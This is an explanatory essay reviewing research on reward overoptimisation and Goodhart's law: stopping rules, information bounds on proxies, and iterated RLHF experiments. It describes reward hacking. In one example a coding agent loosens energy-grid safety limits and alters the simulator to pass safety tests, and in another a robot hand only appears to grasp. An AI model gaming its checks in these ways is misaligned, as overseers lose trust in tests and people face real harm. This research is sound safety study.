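The decline starts slowly, so it does little harm at first but is hard to detect. Ten hours after the peak, the slow agent has lowered true utility by 0.14 points, less than 1% of its value. Someone who can detect only falls of at least half a point will notice after about 19 hours and keep 0.7 points of the gain. If they can detect only falls of at least a full point, they will notice after 27 hours and keep 0.2 points.

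People who check at intervals take longer to detect a decline. In the worst case, one check comes half an interval before the peak and the next comes half an interval after it, and both show the same utility. The decline then doesn't show until the following check, one and a half intervals after the peak. To be sure of detecting it before the gain is lost, people must check the slow agent at least every 20 hours and the fast one at least every 12 minutes.

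Someone who knows only the direction of change can't work out these figures. People who stop when things get worse don't need to calculate the safe distance, but they still don't know how often to check.

### Neth's caveats

Neth warns that true utility may respond to the agent only after a delay. Suppose people check the slow agent once a day. If they see the feed's current value, they find 19.2 after one day and 18.8 after two, so they stop with a gain of nearly 0.8. If each reading is a day old, they don't see the fall until the third day, when true utility is down to about 17.1, a loss of 0.9. With the fast agent, a lag of less than 15 minutes also turns a gain into a loss.

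True utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile parties, either of which could lower it while the agent was doing good. People who followed the rule would then switch off a useful agent. The opposite mistake, leaving a harmful agent running, seems more dangerous, because an unrelated improvement, such as a holiday season that cheers users up, could hide the harm.

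The rule also doesn't guarantee a gain. If people name well-being first, true utility may fall from the first minute, and the rule can only keep the loss small. Nor does it tell them what to try next. If they learn only that the last proxy has failed, they have to find a better one by trial and error, and each failed trial lowers true utility a little. All of this assumes that the agent lets people switch it off, which Neth considers easier to achieve than constructing the best proxy for every state.

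### Stopping without watching true utility

Designers can sometimes stop in time without observing true utility. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a rule for doing so when training agents in worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The agent's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that action in that state. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and there is an angle between the proxy and the true reward. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces.

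Training starts inside this solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

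The stopping rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The designers stop training when α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, where α is the angle by which the path has turned from the proxy's direction, because at least one reward that fits the bound is then falling. They can measure α without knowing the true reward, since the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path turns. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the proxy rises at less than half the rate it would if training could still move straight in the proxy's direction.

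The recommender example shows how much depends on θ. The true utility function counts all four attributes equally and the proxy counts only ad revenue, so the real angle between them is 60 degrees. The table applies the rule to an agent that always raises ad revenue as fast as it can. The calculation is illustrative and uses a curved limit on resources instead of one with flat faces.

| Assumed upper bound on the angle | Ad revenue when the agent stops | True utility |
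|---|---|---|
| 80° | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| 70° | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| 60° | 5.0 | 19.8 |
| 45° | 7.1 | 19.2 |
| 30° | 8.7 | 17.2 |

With the correct angle, the agent stops almost exactly at the peak without anyone measuring true utility along the way. A bound that is too cautious gives up some of the gain. A bound of 30 degrees, half the real angle, leaves people worse off than when they started. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all in the worst case.

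Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in simulated grids, cliff edges, branching trees and randomly generated worlds, using randomly chosen pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule. The rule prevented every such decline, but the agents lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. Most experiments would never have shown a decline, so the rule often stopped agents that were doing no harm. The researchers recommend it for cases where avoiding a decline matters more than performance.

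Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a version of the rule that includes reward revision. When the bound no longer rules out a decline, training pauses and the designers obtain a more accurate reward with a smaller θ. They prove that this process ends at the best behaviour for the true reward, provided that repeated requests shrink the angle towards zero. The interval between revisions would vary, depending on when the bound stopped ruling out a decline. The proof assumes a source of ever better rewards and does not address the resources needed to consult one.

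### Where the bound comes from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy or from expert judgments of the true reward. In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper, one reader argues that this misses the main problem. The reader says that maximising a proxy that was close to true utility everywhere would give a nearly optimal result, and that proxies fail because they stop being even roughly right in new circumstances. The reader's example is a colonial bounty on dead snakes, which people collected by farming snakes.

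The objection shows why a reliable θ is hard to get. Officials who had seen only snake hunters would have judged the bounty an accurate proxy and set the bound too low. But the objection doesn't refute the theorem, because a reward that went badly wrong on snake farms could be at a large angle to the true one.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this limit explicit. Building on earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, they replace the angle with a correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that a reference agent encounters. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with r. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, and the new agent gains g on the proxy, its true gain is at least

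r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where χ² measures how far the new agent's behaviour has moved from the reference agent's. Suppose r is 0.6 and g is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.2. If χ² is 2, it allows a loss of 0.2 for the same gain on the proxy.

The guarantee holds only if the agent does nothing that the reference agent never did. Otherwise, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. If no one in the reference data farmed snakes, for example, the formula gives no protection against snake farming. In tests in five environments, Liu and colleagues' agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method, which penalised departures from the reference agent but relied on a single proxy.

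### Stopping rules for language models

Another commenter on the same post doubted that training a language model resembles these small worlds closely enough for the results to apply. More recently, researchers have looked for stopping rules that suit language models.

One approach is to decide in advance how far training may go. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the limit on KL divergence from the original model should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the limit. The achievable improvement grows with the square root of the limit, so it rises by about 40%. These relationships closely fitted the results of experiments in which a large reward model stood in for people and smaller proxies were trained on up to 300,000 of its judgments.

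A limit of this kind caps the available gain without distinguishing a model that has earned its reward from one that has exploited a flaw in the reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in early stopping and KL penalties. Neth's rule is less open to this criticism because it depends on the outcome.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a rule similar to Neth's for companies that run many training jobs at once. Their system periodically scores each model on a measure other than the reward model's score. It ends a job after k consecutive drops and keeps the best saved version. They tested it on simulated jobs, with 60% of the RLHF runs built to overoptimise and the rest healthy. With k set to 2, 98% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimising, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point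 would have ended about 65% of the healthy runs.

When k was 4 or more, the system had to see at least four falls in quality in a row before stopping a job, and it hardly ever did stop one. By default it evaluated each job after every 15% of training, and quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, which left too few evaluations to record four falls. The frequency of evaluation mattered just as much. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

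The same tradeoff appears in the recommender. If people wait for two consecutive falls before stopping, the second fall can come as late as two and a half intervals after the peak. They then have to check the slow agent every 12 hours instead of every 20, and the fast one about every 7 minutes.

Some evidence also comes from actual training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers much more often than those of a model trained without the detector. Stopping also worked better than a KL penalty, which restricted the model throughout training.

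Stopping late does much less harm in training than after deployment. Zhang and colleagues lose some computing time when their system reacts two evaluations after the peak, but they still have the saved model from before the decline. The operators of a recommender can restore last month's ranking algorithm just as easily, but that won't undo the effects the feed has already had on its users.

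## How much information people would have to supply

People wouldn't have to keep stopping an agent and correcting its proxy if they could give it a good enough proxy at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for how much information about true utility such a proxy would have to contain. Under their assumptions the minimum can be enormous, mainly because the designer has to prepare for many situations, most of which never arise.

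In their model, a designer sends the agent a message about true utility, and the agent builds a proxy from that message. The agent then learns exactly how its world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, so the model doesn't cover an agent trained to copy what people do.

Marklund and colleagues measure information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

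### Where catastrophe begins

A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor. It is useless but harmless, because it lacks the knowledge to do much damage. Marklund and colleagues define the contemporary value as the best average true utility that such uninformed behaviour can achieve. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, since it will rearrange the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people. The primordial value is the best average true utility that an arbitrary reward can produce.

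The safety threshold lies between these two values, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. The lowest threshold allowed, here called the baseline, is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the true utility that the arbitrary reward produces.

The paper's example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The designer can correct the reward to rule out this trick, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

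Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, have since criticised a definition of this kind because it depends on what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do. Their new scale runs from the value of a world without the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a small grid world, these values are 7.8 and 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the state of the world when the agent arrives and 3.7 from improvements people would later make themselves. An agent that froze the world on arrival would therefore take people almost halfway down the scale, even though true utility never fell below its starting level. The new definition changes what counts as a catastrophe, but the earlier bound still holds mathematically.

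### Why one safe outcome is not enough

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew its world could bring that outcome about, averaged over the worlds the designer thinks possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, T the safety threshold and b the baseline. By Theorem 1, an agent can average at least T only if its proxy contains at least

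(1/p) × [T·log₂(T/b) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about true utility. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability b.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with an imaginary world in which every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, which makes the primordial value 0.01. In this world the bound holds without the added half standard deviation, so b is also 0.01. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable, so p is one in a million. The designer doesn't know which group that is, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

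If the proxy contains no information about safety, the agent's choice is safe 1% of the time. An agent that chose plans at random could be safe much more often, because in the model most plans can be harmless even when most outcomes are not.

Suppose the designer wants a safe outcome half the time, so T is 0.5. Picking out a safe outcome in one group takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Succeeding in only half the groups halves that to 3.3 bits per group, and because it doesn't matter which half, the designer needs one bit less per group, or 2.3 bits. But any of the million groups may be the attainable one, and learning what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designer has to supply 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

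The table shows how the minimum changes with each assumption.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | one in a million | 6.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | one in a million | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 billion |

The minimum amount of information people must supply depends most on how hard outcomes are to attain. If outcomes become a thousand times harder to attain, the minimum grows a thousandfold. Requiring a safe outcome 99% of the time instead of half the time less than triples it.

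At one comparison a minute, 2.3 million comparisons would take one person about 19 years of full-time work, which a large company could pay for. Marklund and colleagues discuss much larger amounts of information. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest specifying one record might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

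The bound may not reach terabytes. It counts the bits needed to pick out some safe record, not a particular one, so it is that large only if safe records are extraordinarily rare. They may be, since most possible strings of data are gibberish, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how rare.

### What a comparison is worth

Real comparisons usually carry less than one bit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made nearly 32,000 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried about 0.33 bits about which bar was closer. If people's judgments of an AI's outputs were equally informative, they would need to make about 7 million comparisons instead of 2.3 million. The number may be higher still, because a flaw in a long piece of code is often harder to see than the angle of a bar.

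In Xing's model, a 50–50 split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that people failed to notice an important difference. When people are half as attentive, each judgment provides about a quarter as much information. If people choose the better of two answers only 52.5% of the time, a developer needs at least 324 independent judgments to identify it with 95% reliability. Choosing better questions doesn't help unless it also makes people look more carefully.

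An agent can learn the wrong goal even from unlimited comparisons. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A standard method of learning rewards can confuse the two, because people's choices depend partly on what they expect to happen later.

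A small error in the proxy can cause large losses. Suppose an agent waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, loses 1 point by taking it, collects 20 points and starts waiting again. It averages about 0.19 points a step. Now suppose the proxy gives the agent 1 point for the step that loses 1, because people often choose that step on the way to something good. Under the proxy, staying there earns 1 point a step and completing the cycle earns only about 0.21, so the agent will stay forever if it can, and people will lose 1 point at every step.

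The number of bits is therefore only a minimum. A designer could supply that many and still leave the agent with a bad proxy.

### When outcomes resemble each other

The least realistic assumption in Theorem 1 is that the true utility of one outcome reveals nothing about the true utility of any other. For example, someone who has learned that a blackout in one town is bad doesn't need to be told that a blackout in the next town is also bad.

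Theorem 2 partly relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true utility, so one lesson covers the whole category, but the utilities of different categories are unrelated. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in the most attainable category.

How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. Suppose each category contains 10,000 outcomes, each attainable one time in a million. If these chances are independent, the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given category about 1% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 230. If the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, the minimum doesn't fall at all.

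Marklund and colleagues assume the latter when they argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem for their coding agent. This assumption favours their conclusion. Similar outcomes probably do tend to be attainable together, but an agent that can't produce one exact record of a well-run grid can often produce another that is just as good.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the set of results an agent can attain is unrelated to what people value. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the current state of the world contains evidence about people's preferences. People have long been improving their surroundings, and they evolved to want the oxygen that was already there. An agent could learn something about true utility from this evidence without a message from the designer.

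Generalising from examples also leaves room for rare but serious mistakes. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where no state is perfect, a proxy can be right about every state but one and still lead to the worst state. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four settings. The proxy scores three settings correctly but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains crash. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a test that tolerated even one error could miss such a proxy. They prove only that such a proxy exists, whereas Theorem 1 concerns average performance.

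### A little information for a limited agent

Very little information may be enough if the agent is less capable. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, states that for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within the budget, combined with some limit on the agent, produces more true utility on average than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed plans, which look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out not to be.

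The limited agent starts by choosing among those plans at random, then shifts towards plans with higher proxy scores, subject to a penalty based on the KL divergence from its original random choice. In the proof, the proxy is a weak signal of true utility plus random noise. A slight shift towards higher scores raises true utility on average, because the noise is as likely to favour a bad plan as a good one.

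Suppose one of two plans is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. Following a hint that is right 55% of the time raises the average to 0.51, even though the hint carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information. An agent that could search billions of plans might instead find one that scored highly only because of an error in the proxy.

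The theorem doesn't specify how to find a suitable proxy or how tightly to limit the agent, and it doesn't guarantee a large gain. Marklund and colleagues compare the limit to the KL penalties and early stopping that developers already use in training.

### Specifying step by step

The million groups in the worked example make the message long only because the designer has to write it before anyone knows which group is attainable. Suppose the agent first reports which outcomes it can attain and then waits for instructions. A seven-bit message can point to any one of 128 outcomes, and the chance that at least one of them is safe is about 72%. Seven bits would therefore do better than the target that required at least 2.3 million bits when the designer wrote the message in advance. But to write the seven-bit message, somebody might have to examine all 128 outcomes and judge each one correctly.

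Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game has the same advantage. In each round, the human names J of the L attributes, which takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose J things from L. Naming one of the recommender's four attributes takes 2 bits. Naming five attributes out of a hundred takes about 26 bits, so the human could do this 89,000 times before sending 2.3 million bits. (When they name more than one attribute, they must also say how to weigh them, which takes extra bits.)

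These messages are short partly because the human responds only to states that actually arise. Another reason is that true utility changes smoothly, so what matters most now will still matter most after a small step. In Theorem 1's setting, by contrast, even the smallest change could lead to an outcome the human knows nothing about.

But the comparison understates the effort of revision, because it counts only what the human sends, not the work of deciding what to send. The game assumes that the human can see every new state and correctly judge which attributes matter most in it. If each judgment required 1,000 comparisons, 89,000 rounds would require 89 million. Revising step by step saves effort only if people need few rounds or can judge the current state easily.

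Marklund and colleagues expect that continually updating the reward would reduce how much the designer must specify in advance. The designer could give feedback after watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and their later paper on the definition of catastrophe doesn't address this question.

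Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already answered a related question in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Each step carries some chance of irreparable harm, and these risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over a thousand steps.

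Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is infallible. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the share of steps at which the agent asks for help can approach zero, and so can its extra risk compared with the mentor. This also requires that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and Theorem 1 rules out that kind of similarity. The mentor demonstrates actions and never revises a proxy, so the result doesn't show when revision would work.

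Even when a human and an AI can exchange messages, the number they need can still grow with the number of possible states of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied how many messages the two must exchange before they roughly agree on the expected value of an objective. For one task with D possible states, the number his method needs grows in proportion to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. (These symbols don't refer to agent speed and the update interval here.) If both are 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but D can be vastly larger. In an earlier result by Aaronson, which Nayebi cites, the number of messages doesn't depend on D, but that result applies only when both sides start with the same beliefs about which states are likely.

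## Retraining a reward model in rounds

Chatbot training offers a practical test of revising a reward step by step. Developers can ask people to judge the chatbot's current responses, train a new reward model on those judgments, and use that model to train the chatbot further. Each repetition is a round, and researchers call the procedure iterated RLHF.

### A weekly refresh in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Anthropic. At each turn of a conversation, an assistant offered crowdworkers two replies, and they chose the more helpful one. Anthropic trained the reward model on their choices.

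Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training scored the chatbot higher than the other did, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting the training model's errors. The team blamed a lack of data. The early chatbots rarely wrote excellent answers, so the reward models had seen few examples of what separates an excellent answer from a good one.

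They therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from the newest chatbots, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and new chatbots. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. Because training makes a chatbot's answers less varied, they kept several versions in use at once.

To check that the gains weren't just due to more data, they trained two chatbots on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from the earliest model. The other used equal shares from the earliest model, from a version whose replies a reward model chose from several candidates, and from the weekly refreshed chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. Newer data therefore helped even when the amount stayed the same, though the mixture makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from the weekly refresh.

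The experiment also doesn't show whether a week was short enough, because the team didn't compare different intervals. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta's Llama 2 developers also typically worked in weekly cycles. They started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

### A formula for k rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much extra rounds might be worth. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, trained chatbots on those smaller models, and watched what happened to the gold score. In a single round it followed

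R = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the gold score, which starts at zero when training begins, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current chatbot and the original one. The constant α sets how much the gold score rises per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the chatbot moves further away. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so overoptimisation began later.

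Now suppose that developers split the same total distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Each round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the score. Adding up all k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The table applies this formula to a total distance of 20, with illustrative values of 0.3 for α and 0.12 for β.

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round (d/k) | Gold score |
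|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 3.80 |

At a fixed total distance, each doubling of k adds βd log 2, which is 1.66 here. The second round adds this much, but a second gain of the same size takes two more rounds, and a third takes four more.

Rearranging the formula gives a limit that doesn't appear in the paper. The score is positive only while log(d/k) is less than α/β, so d/k must stay below e^(α/β). With the values in the table, that limit is about 12.2 per round, however many rounds there are. A chatbot that moves 5 units in every round gains about 0.53 points each time, but one that moves 13 units loses about 0.1, so extra rounds lower its score further. The limit applies to the distance covered per update, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game limits εδ.

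A round gains most if it stops at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), or about 37% of this limit. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, that point is at only about 14% of the KL divergence at which the round's gain disappears. In the example, developers should stop each round at a KL divergence of about 20, although the score wouldn't fall back to its value at the start of the round until about 148.

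### How far to trust the formula

Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in different rounds add up. They didn't test either assumption, and they present the formula as an analysis of what would follow if both held.

If the coefficients are constant, each round can safely go as far as the last. But in the recommender, the safe distance shrank as the feed improved. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the earliest model, but only 67% of the time for answers from the refreshed chatbots, because good answers are harder to tell apart. However, later reward models can learn from all the comparisons collected so far, which should make them more reliable. The coefficients could therefore change in either direction.

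The formula must also fail when rounds become very short, since it implies that enough rounds would produce an unlimited score. Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, k, which they leave to future work. Each new reward model also needs enough data. In the same experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so developers with a fixed number of comparisons can't divide them into ever smaller rounds.

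### What more rounds don't fix

Some of the gap between proxy and true score comes from noise. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated random error. Training that favours high scores then favours errors that raise the score as well as good answers. If the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues associate this loss with α, which extra rounds don't change. Because of it, quality rises more slowly than the scores do, but it doesn't fall.

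They attribute the decline mainly to β. A reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length after the answers have become far too long. New comparisons can correct this error because they include the overlong answers.

Fresh comparisons don't help if the judges are wrong. This problem can't arise in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold model is right by definition, but they mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, and a reward model retrained every week on such judgments will keep learning to favour broken links. The company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

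The judges may also be asked the wrong question. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and pick the more harmful of two replies. From this data, the reward model could learn what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a difficult request looks like. At one stage, many of the resulting chatbots recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied the missing information. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

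Developers also can't simply remove people from the process. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the reward model alongside the chatbot reduces the problem of outdated rewards. But it warns that the two can settle into a new, better hidden form of exploitation, and that reward models that learn only from their own judgments often fail to become reliable.

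### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) presents what Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi call the first systematic study of overoptimisation across several rounds. Their chatbot had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the study treated its scores as the true ones.

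In each round, the current chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better answer in each. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the chatbot against it for 6,000 steps. They ran each version of the procedure for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices) and in one case with four seeds. Throughout training, they tested the chatbot on 2,000 instructions it had not seen.

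After one round, the true score rose and then collapsed, turning negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds in which each chatbot started from the original model, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence.

Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on three sets of comparisons: those from the newest round only, a sample from every round with the total size held constant, and everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but training the reward model then took more compute with every round.

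This advantage probably comes partly from having more data. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on everything had four times as many comparisons as one trained on only the newest batch. But the newest-batch reward model had no more data than in the first round, and the chatbot trained on it still avoided the collapse. Both the freshness and the amount of the data therefore seem to matter, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets.

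Combining old reward models worked less well than combining old data. Averaging the models' scores or parameters improved little on using the latest reward model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did much better, and by the fourth round came close to the results of keeping all the data.

For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. The average scores showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's and the judge's scores, they found that the two diverged again late in every round, as the chatbot's answers became less like those in the training data.

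It isn't clear that more rounds would remove the remaining gap. Ideally, the process would reach a stable reward model, meaning that developers could train a chatbot against it, collect fresh comparisons, retrain, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point, but it requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the chatbot's answers. The usual training method doesn't generally meet this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make very different answers the best ones.

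The experiment is small by current standards, and its judge had none of the fatigue or inconsistency of human judges. Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot overoptimised about as much as a smaller one. This gives some reason to expect similar patterns at larger scale, but they compared only two sizes.

### When the correction comes too late

The model used to start each round made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues tried restarting from the original model, continuing with the latest chatbot, and starting from a blend of the latest chatbot and its previous starting point. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable.

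Chatbots that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even with new reward models. When the researchers handled the comparisons the same way but restarted the chatbot each time, the results improved in every round. Blending helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

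Gao and colleagues' formula adds up the distances covered in successive rounds, which makes sense only if each round continues from the last. That approach failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The formula also assumes that a new reward model restores the chatbot's ability to improve, whatever happened before, but in the experiment a round that went too far also damaged the rounds after it.

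Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the chatbot's answers. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers a chatbot already produces more likely and others less likely, so it has little to work with once those answers become too similar. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same problem in long training runs, where making the chatbot's choice of words more random only delayed the loss of variety.

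Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that standard training can raise the average reward at every step while making the best answer exponentially rarer. In their constructed example, the original model needs an average of at most six attempts to produce one of the best answers. Because training first favours answers that are merely good, that average then grows exponentially with 1/√g, where g is the shortfall from the best possible reward that the developers are willing to accept. Training eventually finds the best answer again, but takes exponentially long to do so.

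Suppose the chance of a good answer falls from one in six to one in a million. With 1,024 answers in each training batch, only about one batch in a thousand will contain a good one. Even a perfect reward model can't reward an answer that the chatbot never writes. Human judges have the same problem, because the reward model learns little about good answers from a comparison of two bad ones.

Huang and colleagues assume a fixed, correct reward, so their result concerns the difficulty of recovering lost variety, not the errors of a proxy reward. They also prove that penalising divergence from the original model doesn't solve the problem in their example. A strong penalty keeps the model from reaching a nearly optimal score, and a weak one lets it almost stop giving the best answer before it reaches that score. Their remedy is to penalise divergence from the latest version of the model, updating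 that reference as training proceeds, so that each step is short and tightly limited. This suggests that continuing to train the latest chatbot can work if no single step changes it too much.

Developers who notice a collapse can also resume training from an earlier version of the agent. The system in *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, checks for a lasting fall in the variety of an agent's answers combined with a reward that has stopped rising. When it finds both, it returns to the last version saved before the collapse and resumes training more slowly, with a stronger incentive for the agent to vary its answers.

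### Why the failed run is still useful

Restarting discards the overoptimised chatbot but can keep what people learned from it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) shows how valuable those lessons can be. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert and wrote a critique and a score for each story. A second copy of Qwen3-8B learned from these critiques and served as the reward model.

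Like Wolf and colleagues, they found that overoptimisation was hard to reverse. They then used the reward models from successive rounds to train a fresh chatbot each time. The first reward model, trained only on stories from the original model, did not produce a chatbot as good as the one trained directly on the expert's scores, but the reward models from the second and third rounds did.

On the original model's stories, all these reward models agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps of training, the later reward models, which had already learned from stories by chatbots at a similar stage, agreed with the expert more closely than the earlier ones. A test on the original model's stories would therefore not have shown which reward model was safe to use.

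### The world has no saved copy

All these remedies require a copy of the model saved before the damage, but restoring a deployed agent from that copy does not reverse the effects its predecessor had on the world.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game, a human who returns late can still recover some of the lost well-being. If the recommender has raised ad revenue to 9 and reduced well-being to 3.07, the human can include well-being in the reward and have the agent return some of the resources. In the model, resources are equally easy to move in either direction. Real changes are often harder to undo. Users who have left a site may not come back when its feed improves, and an agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger can't take it back.

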